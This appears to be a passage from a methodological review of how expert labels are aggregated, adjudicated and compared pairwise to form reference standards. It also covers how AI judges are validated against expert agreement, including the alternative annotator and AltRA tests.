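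*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid-Skene method with majority voting in two situations. When most workers answer carelessly, Dawid-Skene can find the few good ones, while under majority voting the careless workers outvote them. When there are two types of items and some workers are expert in only one, Dawid-Skene can do worse than majority voting because it gives those workers the most weight on both types. A panel that judges research reports could easily have this second problem if one member is good at checking statistics and another at checking historical sources.

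Without an answer key, the method can weight experts only by their agreement with each other. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". An expert who keeps noticing a flaw that her colleagues miss will be given less weight as a result. The method helped little with the correlated AI judges in Kohli's study, lowering accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and raising it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Independent votes would have reached about 94% and 96%, respectively.

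### Forms of adjudication

Adjudication adds something that counting votes can't, because someone looks at the disputed item again. It takes three main forms:

- In discussion to consensus, experts judge alone and then talk through their disagreements until they settle on one verdict.
- In a senior ruling, two or more experts judge alone, and a more experienced colleague decides the cases on which they differ.
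- In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their own. They repeat this for several rounds, and the result may be a consensus or simply the middle answer.

The second round of scoring in *SummEval* resembled a Delphi round, and in both, agreement can rise even if the answers don't improve.

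A senior adjudicator who rules only when two experts disagree cannot correct the mistakes they share. Suppose that all three make independent mistakes and are each right 82.4% of the time. The final labels are then right 92% of the time, the same as for a majority of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. Even an infallible adjudicator would raise the figure only to 97%, because both experts make the same mistake on the remaining 3% of pairs and she never reviews them.

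### When a second look helps

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of voting and adjudication for testing AI. Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

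The consensus grade matched the three specialists' majority vote on 1,700 photographs. It was higher than the vote on 97 and lower on 16. The specialists agreed after discussion that 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. Individually, they had caught 74% to 82% of these, and their majority vote caught 88%. For the other 25, at least two of the three must have given a milder grade at first and changed their minds during the discussion.

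Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion also graded the photographs, which allows a fairer test of voting. Each caught 75% or 76% of the cases of at least moderate disease. A majority vote of the three caught 84%, close to the figure of about 85% expected if they had missed cases independently.

The causes of the remaining errors suggest why. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens, and 16% involved confusion between a microaneurysm and a small bleed. Most of these are mistakes a colleague can correct by pointing at the picture.

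The consensus also made an AI system's improvement easier to see. Krause and colleagues measured how often the system scored a photograph with at least moderate disease higher than one without. Between an older version and their final one, this figure rose from 0.942 to 0.986 against the consensus, but only from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote.

However, the specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so any lesion that all three missed remained undetected. Krause and colleagues also didn't test whether a second group of specialists would have reached the same consensus, though they suggested that comparison as a next step.

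In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset in which several dermatologists had ranked the skin conditions that each set of photographs might show, out of 419 possibilities. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from having too few experts or unreliable ones, and more or better experts can reduce it. *Inherent uncertainty* remains even with unlimited experts, because the photographs don't contain enough information to determine the condition.

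In an informal follow-up, two dermatologists reviewed cases with especially uncertain labels and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. Discussion could still have produced a single diagnosis for each case, but it couldn't have added information that was missing from the photographs.

One case shows how a single label can leave out a serious possibility. Five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as a possible diagnosis. Four listed hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, often as their first choice. One AI model's three suggestions included both conditions, while another's left out melanoma. If the reference standard had been only "hemangioma", both models would have been marked correct.

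Stutz and colleagues generated many sets of probabilities consistent with the dermatologists' rankings instead of choosing one label. They scored the models against each set and averaged the results. At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty about the most likely condition, and a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points across the sets. Scores against single labels were usually too high. The size of the effect depends on how much researchers trust the rankings. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so the paper reports results for a range of levels.

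### Forum AI's pipeline

A more recent procedure combines written standards, adjudication and voting. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how the company Forum AI builds reference standards for AI answers about the news:

1. Senior experts, such as former intelligence directors, assess AI answers in interviews and explain their reasoning. A small in-house group turns the interviews into written standards and revises them until other experts can apply them consistently.
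2. Two experts who didn't help write the standards label the same answers independently.
3. A senior expert rules on their disagreements. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company rewrites it.
4. Some disagreements reflect what the paper calls "reasonable pluralism" rather than an unclear standard. A larger group of experts then decides, using the same guidelines.
5. If that group can't agree, it takes a majority vote.

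On test items the company had set aside, alpha was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.69 for whether the source was state-controlled, and 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral. It was 0.65 for which way an answer leaned, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

With two labels, an alpha of 0.72 means that the independent experts disagreed on at most about 14% of items, so the senior expert decided at most about 22 of the roughly 160 neutrality labels. Experts usually agree far less on which of two reports is better.

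All five authors work for Forum AI, which has an interest in the method's success. The paper argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products and that independent evaluators should do it using expert judgment, a service Forum AI provides. By the same reasoning, someone outside Forum AI needs to test its method. The most useful test would have a second set of senior experts write standards and rule on the same answers. The paper accepts that an equally qualified panel might produce materially different labels.

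### Objections to adjudication

Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way. This is clearly right when the dispute is about taste. If two writers prefer different stories, a third writer's preference doesn't show that one of them was wrong.

Adjudication is more convincing when the adjudicator has something the first experts lacked, such as more time, a copy of the cited source or a colleague who can point to a lesion. Researchers can test whether adjudication helps by having two adjudicators rule separately on the same disputed items. If the adjudicators agree no more often than chance, their rulings add little except an appearance of certainty. If they agree on nearly all of the items, the original disagreements were probably slips.

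Discussion has a different weakness. The most senior or confident person may win whether or not she is right. In the study of eye photographs, one specialist's grades before the discussion were much closer to the eventual consensus than the other two's, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 compared with 0.82 and 0.80. That specialist may have seen more in the photographs or may have been more persuasive, and it is hard to tell which.

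Researchers have to weigh the risk of deference against the benefits of discussion. If only one of three experts finds a fatal error in a proof, a majority vote will discard her finding, but in a discussion she may convince the others. Researchers can keep much of this benefit by recording independent verdicts first, circulating the reasons without names, as in the Delphi method, and then holding a second vote by secret ballot instead of asking for a spoken consensus. They can also check whether the senior panelist's first verdict prevails more often on matters of taste than on matters that someone can look up, which would suggest deference.

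A third problem, which Aroyo and Welty also warned about, is that written standards may increase agreement by narrowing the question. Under Forum AI's standards, an answer that argues one side at the user's request is neutral, and one that refuses the request is not. An expert who thinks a neutral answer should always mention the other side has to set that view aside. The company does not claim that its definitions are the only or best ones.

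Similarly, the specialists grading the eye photographs settled many disputes by agreeing on more precise boundaries between grades. Afterward, they said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

Narrowing the question is often reasonable. A newspaper that wants to know whether an AI system cites state-controlled outlets needs a definition, and two experts using different definitions would be of little use. But results against such a reference standard show how well a judge applies the definition, and researchers should describe them that way. Forum AI compared its AI judge with two coding agents that had to invent a scoring system without seeing the experts' labels. The company's judge identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, while the agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. "Bad" included commercial and informal sources, so the agents may have failed partly because nobody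 had told them what the word meant.

Neither standards nor adjudication can make labels reliable when the experts barely agree initially. Dautovi and Wu had raters settle their disagreements, but still concluded that the final labels couldn't establish how accurate their tool was.

### When to keep all the votes

A single label is best when there is a fact to find, such as whether a patch crashes on a certain input.

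Keeping the full set of votes is better when experts still disagree after checking the facts and clarifying the question, or when a minority opinion has serious consequences, as with melanoma. Forum AI acknowledges that its single labels can erase meaningful ambiguity and plans to mark contested cases.

How expert opinions are combined also matters when the judge is supposed to express uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) studied a method in which an AI model lists several possible diagnoses and researchers adjust the length of the list so that it includes the right one in a chosen share of cases. Lists adjusted using one voted label per case, with a target of 72%, fell short by an average of 10% when measured against the experts' actual opinions. Drawing labels in proportion to those opinions eliminated the shortfall.

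A simple way to use all the votes is to give a judge credit equal to the share of experts who made the same choice. An assisted non-expert who prefers report A gets full credit if all five experts chose it, 0.6 if three did and 0.4 if two did. A majority vote would give her 1, 1 and 0, treating a narrow split as if it were unanimous. Her average credit equals her expected score against a randomly chosen expert, so at 71% agreement the ceiling is again between 71% and 82%, but one expert's vote no longer decides whether she was completely right or completely wrong.

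Votes from a small panel are a rough guide to what experts in general think. If three out of five prefer report A, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would prefer it runs from about 15% to 95%. Researchers who adjudicate can avoid losing information by publishing the independent votes and the experts' reasons alongside the final label. Others can then recalculate the results with a different rule for combining the votes, or ask new experts about the disputed items.

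## Pairwise expert preferences as a reference standard

Panels and adjudication deal with disagreements after experts have given their verdicts. Researchers can also try to prevent some disagreements by asking experts which of two reports is better, which is easier than scoring each report from 1 to 5.

The main argument for pairwise comparison is that experts don't need to share a scale. A lenient expert would raise both outputs' scores by the same amount, so leniency doesn't affect which output the expert prefers.

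Pairwise comparison removes level noise, meaning differences in how strictly experts grade, but not differences in taste or priorities. It would therefore have reduced disagreement much more among the psychiatrists, who differed greatly in strictness, than among the HealthBench physicians, who did not.

### Studies that used both methods

The best test is to have the same people both rate and compare the same work. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did this with 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three categories. They scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. They used the scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs drawn from the same paintings.

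The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them. The researchers ranked the paintings by each specialist's answers and measured how well the rankings matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. However, the comparison rankings used far more judgments, because each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one score per aspect. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences over the same 612 pairs, the gap was smaller, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. The specialists spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons and about 7 on scoring.

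The gain was smaller still for translations. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation all three ways. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for their verdicts on which translation was better.

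| Language pair | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Plain preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Plain preference barely improved agreement. One likely reason is that the researchers had already converted the error scores into preferences, which cancels out differences in leniency. Marking errors side by side helped more, apparently because translators who worked on one translation at a time often marked an error in one and missed the same error in another. For Chinese, they marked the same words in both translations for 27% of shared errors when they worked on one translation at a time and 68% when they worked side by side. But they did the single marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so other changes may have contributed.

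Two other studies favor comparison over rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, reports a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

Higher reliability doesn't prove that comparison measures quality better than scoring, and the two methods can favor different work. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores and comparisons of AI responses from people. When the scores were converted into preferences, allowing ties, they differed from the direct comparisons on 58% of 500 pairs. Most of these differences involved responses that people saw as close in quality. In at least one case, annotators gave a higher score to the more detailed response but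 preferred the more accurate one when comparing them.

Whether people compared or scored answers also changed which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built one system that chose its answers using a model trained on scores, and another that used a model trained on comparisons. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained system led an unimproved model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained system led it by 5.3. When people scored answers, the score-trained system did slightly better, leading the unimproved model by 5 points, while the comparison-trained system led it by 4.

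### From comparisons to a ranking

To turn many comparisons into a ranking, researchers often use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each system a positive number, its strength *s*. The probability that an expert prefers system A's output to system B's is

P(A beats B) = *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose experts prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in another 60 of 100. Strengths of 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C fit these results exactly, because 9/(9 + 6) and 6/(6 + 4) are both 60%. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 9/(9 + 4), or 69%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. When there are more systems and no strengths fit the results exactly, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely.

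The prediction about A and C depends on the assumption that one number can describe each system. The model can't represent a cycle in which experts usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle can occur when A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the most complete, and experts weight these qualities differently. Individual specialists in the painting study rarely contradicted themselves in this way. Cycles or similar inconsistencies appeared in at most 4.5% of the sets of three paintings they had compared.

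As with system-level agreement, random variation averages out over many comparisons, so a ranking can be stable even if single verdicts are not. The painting study repeatedly split its five specialists into two groups and ranked the paintings separately from each group's verdicts. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.836, although kappa for single pairs was only 0.373.

The translation study shows the same contrast. All three methods produced the same winner in all five pairs of Chinese-to-English systems and in four of five pairs for German. In the remaining German pair, the other system won on plain preference, but not by a statistically significant margin. On individual passages, however, marking errors in one translation at a time gave the same result as stating a plain preference only about 55% of the time, with ties counted as a possible result.

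A ranking of systems can't show whether a judge was right about a particular pair of reports. Suppose experts prefer A's reports to B's 60% of the time over 100 tasks. Perhaps 60% of experts prefer A's report on every task, or perhaps all experts prefer A's report on 60 tasks and B's on the other 40. The ratio of Bradley-Terry strengths is 3 to 2 in both cases. But a judge who always chooses A agrees with most experts on every task in the first case, and disagrees with all of them on 40 tasks in the second. This judge could also rank the two systems correctly without assessing the reports' quality, if it could recognize A's writing style.

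Researchers can get a reliable ranking of individual outputs by comparing each one many times, as the painting study did. This is much harder with long reports. If each comparison took an hour, as in *GDPval*, having five experts each judge 612 pairs would take more than 3,000 hours in total. The reports would also have to answer the same question, since it makes little sense to ask whether a report on tax law is better than one on batteries.

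### What a comparison leaves out

Bradley-Terry strengths are only relative. Strengths of 90, 60 and 40 give the same predictions as 9, 6 and 4, so three excellent systems and three useless ones could have identical results. A single comparison has the same limitation. If two patches both crash a program, a reviewer can still say which is better written. An assisted non-expert who chooses the same patch then gets full marks, even though she should have rejected both.

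A plain preference also doesn't record how much better one output is. A judge who errs on ten nearly equal pairs gets the same score as one who prefers a report with a fatal mistake ten times. Song and colleagues kept some of this information by letting translators choose between "better" and "much better".

Scores can supply the scale that comparisons lack. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* used comparisons to rank the paintings, then placed the ranking on the five-point scale using a few paintings whose scores the specialists largely agreed on. With these anchors, the Bradley-Terry model and Elo, a rating method best known from chess, gave scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them. The anchored scores still show only what these specialists meant by a 3 or a 4.

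### When more than one answer is reasonable

An expert may also think that both reports are acceptable but have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for both comparisons and single ratings. It calls a rating *indeterminate* when a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. A study can make the rater pick one answer (a *forced choice*) or let the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable (a *response set*).

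Forced choices discard information that no later calculation can fully recover. The same 60–40 vote for report A over report B could come from 100 experts who would all accept either report, or from 60 who would accept only A and 40 who would accept only B.

Forcing experts to choose between two answers can make a worse AI judge score higher than a better one. Suppose experts consider whether each of 100 reports is good enough to publish. They think 60 clearly are, 20 clearly aren't, and either answer is reasonable for the other 20. When forced to choose, they cautiously answer "no" for those 20. One AI judge shares their view of every report but answers "yes" when both answers are reasonable, so it matches them on 80 reports. A second judge is wrong about ten of the clear cases but answers "no" on the doubtful ones, so it scores higher, matching them on 90.

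*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, tested the idea on ratings of toxic comments. It compared five commercial models and found that common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one its own approach selected. The published version covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, which involve properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity.

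The experiments worked as follows:

1. The researchers asked each model to rate the same items by forced choice and by response set, repeating each request ten times.
2. They had only forced choices from people, so they simulated people's response sets. They varied the probability that someone who had given a negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one.
3. They selected the best AI judge by each of several agreement measures.
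4. They checked how well each selected judge did two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs had a certain property.

The AI judges differed widely in how they handled doubtful cases. When a judge had rated a summary as not fluent, the probability that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better on one forced-choice measure, even though its estimate was 28 percentage points further off.

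The size of these effects in practice is uncertain because nobody asked the human raters for response sets. The researchers used the AI judges' range of values for people, who may behave differently. None of the 11 tasks involved experts choosing between long reports. Still, the reversals show that a high agreement rate on forced choices isn't enough to select a judge when many items have more than one reasonable answer.

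Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option where possible, and otherwise collecting response sets. In their simulations, about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct most of the problem. In comparisons, a tie needs a careful definition because it could mean that both reports are good, that both are bad or that the expert can't tell. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by asking which report is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable.

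### How ties and easy pairs raise agreement

Agreement rates depend on how researchers count ties, as the different scoring rules in *GDPval* and other studies showed. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, reports that pairs of AI judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a separate verdict. When the researchers excluded comparisons that either judge called a tie, agreement rose to between 82% and 91%. The paper cites a similar rise for people in an earlier study, from about 63% to 81%.

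Dropping ties raises agreement because experts tend to call ties on the hardest pairs. Suppose two experts always agree on 50 clear pairs and guess independently on 50 toss-ups. If they must choose, they will agree on 75% of all pairs. If each calls a random half of the toss-ups ties, they will give the same verdict on only 69% of all pairs. But if researchers drop every pair that either expert called a tie, 62.5 pairs will remain on average, and the experts will agree on 90% of them. Their ability to judge the reports is the same in all three cases.

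The number of ties also depends on the expert and the method. In the painting study, one specialist never called a tie, while another called one in about 26% of comparisons. For Chinese-to-English translations, 7% of comparisons were ties when translators marked errors one by one, compared with 19% when they simply stated a preference. Two studies that exclude ties may therefore leave out very different shares of the hard pairs.

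Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing pairs that differ more in quality. The Bradley-Terry model shows how large this effect can be if each report has its own strength and experts decide independently:

| Ratio of the reports' strengths | Experts who prefer the stronger report | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 56% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 68% |
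| 9 to 1 | 90% | 82% |

If experts split 2-to-1 on half of a benchmark's pairs of reports and 9-to-1 on the other half, two experts would be expected to agree 69% of the time. A judge who always chose the stronger report would be expected to match one expert 78% of the time. If the benchmark's makers dropped the closer pairs, these figures would rise to 82% and 90%.

Easy pairs, which Lv and colleagues deliberately left out, are reasonable for testing whether a judge can catch serious failures, but they can't show whether it can tell a good report from a slightly better one. Researchers can show the difference by reporting agreement separately for pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart, based on scores from experts who did not take part in the comparisons.

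## Matching expert agreement as the test for AI judges

Researchers often test whether an AI judge is good enough by comparing how often it agrees with experts to how often experts agree with one another. If the two rates are similar, they conclude that the AI judges at an expert's level.

The argument became popular with MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 and human experts, including some of the researchers, compared pairs of answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

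Developers of newer tests use similar comparisons to support their automated graders. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians, whose scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. In PRBench, o4-mini had a kappa of 0.603 with an expert, compared with 0.589 between two experts. *GDPval* reports that its grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

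If an AI judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another, it is as accurate as they are, provided that its mistakes are as independent of the experts' mistakes as the experts' mistakes are of one another's. Nobody can check whether that condition holds without an answer key.

### What a five-point gap can mean

Even if mistakes are independent, the gap in agreement understates the gap in accuracy. In the independent-error model, experts who agree on 71% of comparisons are each right about 82% of the time. A grader that matches them on 66% is right about 75% of the time:

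*q* = ½ + (0.66 − 0.5)/0.65 ≈ 0.75

The five-point gap in agreement therefore becomes a gap of nearly eight points in accuracy. The grader is wrong on about 25% of comparisons and an expert is wrong on about 18%, so the grader makes over 40% more mistakes.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | An expert is right on | The grader is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 82% of all pairs | 75% of all pairs |
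| Clear pairs and toss-ups | 100% of clear pairs | 88% of clear pairs |
| Grader's errors have a 0.2 correlation with each expert's | 82% of all pairs | 63% of all pairs |

The last row matters because OpenAI trained the grader to compare work in the style of its experts. A grader that has learned some of their mistakes will agree with the experts more often than its accuracy warrants.

These estimates are rough, because GDPval's experts could record ties and because a disagreement over style or layout may have no right answer. OpenAI describes the grader as experimental and not a full substitute for experts.

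### The alternative annotator test

A comparison of two percentages also leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It works as follows:

1. At least three people judge the same sample of items. The researchers recommend 50 to 100 items.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, count how many of the others gave the same verdict as the AI, and how many gave the same verdict as the excluded person.
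3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as the excluded person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the AI. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper and faster the AI is.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

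The recommended margin is 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. It is largest for experts because their time costs the most.

Suppose the AI and an excluded expert judge 100 pairs of reports. The expert's judgment is closer to the colleagues' on 17 pairs, the AI's is closer on 9, and the two are equally close on the other 74. The AI therefore does at least as well as the expert on 83 pairs, and the expert does at least as well as the AI on 91. The AI is eight points behind, but it still wins under a 20-point margin (p ≈ 0.01). If the results for the other experts are similar, the AI passes.

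Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the source of the original argument. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict there on 68% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 66%, so a simple comparison of percentages would have favored the AI. Even a good judge might fail with so little data, since each expert had judged only about 82 of the items and most items had just two verdicts.

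### How much the margin allows

The margin is easiest to interpret when three experts each choose between two options. If the two remaining experts agree on an item, the AI and the excluded expert each match both of them or neither. If they split, the AI and the excluded expert each match one of them, so they do equally well. The difference between the two shares in step 3 therefore equals the difference between the excluded expert's and the AI's rates of agreement with the remaining experts.

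A margin of 0.2 thus lets the AI agree with experts up to 20 points less often than they agree with one another, minus an allowance for chance. In the example above, if experts agree on 71% of pairs, the AI agrees with them on 63%. Under the independent-error model, the AI is right 70% of the time and the experts 82%. Passing the test may be a good reason to replace an expensive expert, but it doesn't show that the AI judges as well as the expert does.

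The margin is even more generous when experts agree less often. A judge that chooses at random matches any expert half the time, so if experts agree on 65% of pairs, it trails them by only 15 points and could pass with several hundred pairs. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise a margin of no more than 0.1 when agreement is low, and ask researchers always to report how often the experts agreed. Even with the smaller margin, a random judge could pass on a large enough sample if experts agreed on less than 60% of pairs.

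Low agreement also makes the test harder to pass in one respect. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and experts are right 70% of the time. The experts then agree with one another on 58% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 60%. The judge's five-point lead in accuracy becomes a two-point lead in agreement, which researchers would need a large sample to distinguish from luck. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, judges likewise needed more items to pass when both they and the human annotators made more mistakes.

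In the code-review study by Pereira and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the choice of margin. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against three experts who had labeled 60 review comments. The model beat none of the experts with a margin of 0.2 or less, two with a margin of 0.3, and all three with a margin of 0.5. Because the labeling is slow and difficult, they concluded that the AI was a justified substitute for an individual expert at margins of 0.3 or more.

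This justification is weak. The experts' agreement stayed the same throughout, so these results show the effect of widening the margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts and a smaller one when agreement is low, and these three experts agreed on only about 66% of comments. In the earlier experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset once the margin exceeded 0.3, so a pass at that level is little evidence of a judge's quality.

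### The AltRA-Test and its adaptive margin

Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for studies in which different people judge different items. The original test can't be used there because it requires the same people's verdicts across many items. The newer test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human verdicts for each. It then replaces one of the three verdicts with the AI's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The AI passes if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human ones.

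The margin depends on how much the experts disagree. By default, replacing a verdict may increase disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by at most 10%. The mixed panels' alpha may therefore be up to 0.04 lower than the human panels' if the human alpha is 0.60, but only 0.01 lower if it is 0.90.

For a choice between two equally common options, both margins can be expressed as the lowest rate at which the AI may agree with an expert, before any allowance for chance:

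| Experts agree with one another | Lowest AI agreement, original test (margin 0.2) | Lowest AI agreement, AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 71% | 51% | 67% |
| 80% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 70% | 88.5% |

The AltRA-Test is much stricter than the original test. A judge with the GDPval grader's 66% agreement would easily pass the original on a reasonably large sample but narrowly fail the AltRA-Test. Under the independent-error model, though, a judge that is right about 76% of the time could still pass the AltRA-Test against experts who are right 82% of the time.

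Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35.3%). Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised this to 47.3%, but gave each model several chances to pass by luck.

Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness. A judge that has passed on one kind of work may therefore not do well on another.

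The two tests also sometimes give different results. With the original test's margin set to 0.1, they gave the same result in 68 of 94 pairings across the nine datasets where both could be used. For news summaries from *SummEval*, the original test passed six of 11 models and the AltRA-Test passed two. There was no answer key to show which test was right.

Omar and colleagues advise using their test only when human agreement reaches an alpha of at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. The ratings of people who agree so little are close to random, so replacing one of them with a random judge changes almost nothing.

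For two equally common options, an alpha of 0.2 corresponds to about 60% raw agreement. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues had a kappa of 0.43, well above this. Several groups in other studies fell below 0.2, including scientists checking human reviewers' criticisms (0.12), raters looking for evidence that code changes worked (0.154) and general readers comparing literary passages (about 0.1). Matching any of these lower-agreement groups would show very little about an AI judge.

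### When the benchmark itself is uncertain

An agreement rate between experts is an estimate and may be too imprecise to serve as a benchmark. In the study of 60 review comments, Claude matched the experts' majority verdict on 71.7%. Pairs of experts agreed on 48%, 73% and 75% of the comments. Claude's agreement rate was therefore either far above the experts' or slightly below it, depending on which pair is the benchmark.

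The small sample makes the comparison even less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's figure runs from about 59% to 81%. With only three experts, it is also unclear whether other programmers would disagree as much as the pair who agreed on 48% of comments.

Comparing the AI's agreement with the expert majority to the agreement between two individual experts is also unfair to the experts, because a majority verdict is usually easier to match. The published counts allow a fairer comparison. Claude gave the same label as all three experts on 17 comments, exactly two on 26, and none on 17. On average it agreed with an individual expert 57% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time. Claude was therefore nine points below the average pair of experts, although it had seemed to match the best pairs when compared with the majority.

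### Different mistakes behind the same rate

Two judges can agree with experts equally often and still make very different mistakes. Suppose each expert chooses the better report 82% of the time and errs at random, regardless of the reports' length. Suppose an AI judge is also right 82% of the time but always errs when the worse report is longer. The AI will then match an expert on about 70% of pairs, as often as two experts match each other.

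In practice the AI would be much less useful. A majority of five experts would be right about 96% of the time, but the AI would repeat the same wrong answers if asked five times. It would also favor any system that wrote long reports. Developers who trained a model on its verdicts would teach the model to write longer reports, whether or not they were better.

Claude's labels for the review comments show such a difference. The three experts were unanimous on 29 comments, which should have been the easiest to label, but Claude disagreed with them on 12 of these (41%). On the 31 comments that split the experts, it disagreed with the majority on five (16%). Radiologists showed the opposite pattern, matching a panel's verdict most often when the panel was unanimous. The samples are small, but Claude does not seem to have labeled the comments as another expert would. Pereira and colleagues found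 that its most common mistake was to call a comment a "valid suggestion" when most experts thought it had identified the known bug.

A judge can also reach high agreement by giving the most common answer. In *SummEval*, experts gave a score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small model called Mistral passed the original test on this quality because it also gave mostly 5s. Stronger models gave 5s only about 30% of the time and did worse. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, and they offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight.

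An average can also hide a model's disagreement with particular groups. DICES-350 is a set of chatbot conversations that people from varied backgrounds rated for safety. Four models passed the AltRA-Test on this dataset when Omar and colleagues used verdicts from all the raters. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

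Mistakes that experts share are even harder to detect. Calderon and colleagues prove that when verdicts are labels, the ideal judge in their test always gives the majority's answer. It gets a perfect score even on items where the majority is wrong. In one simulation by Omar and colleagues, all the human annotators tended to choose the same wrong label. AIs that were more accurate than the people passed 100% of the time when they shared this tendency and 91% of the time when they didn't.

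### When AI judges agree with one another

AI judges can agree because they respond to the same superficial features, yet researchers sometimes use several judges and treat their agreement as evidence that the verdicts are right. For example, if two judges each independently pick the longer report 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs. But if length is unrelated to quality, each will match the experts on only half of those pairs.

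Kohli's nine models shared so many errors that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Shared errors may be why the two AI judges in *LitReview Arena* agreed so often on qualities for which they matched experts poorly.

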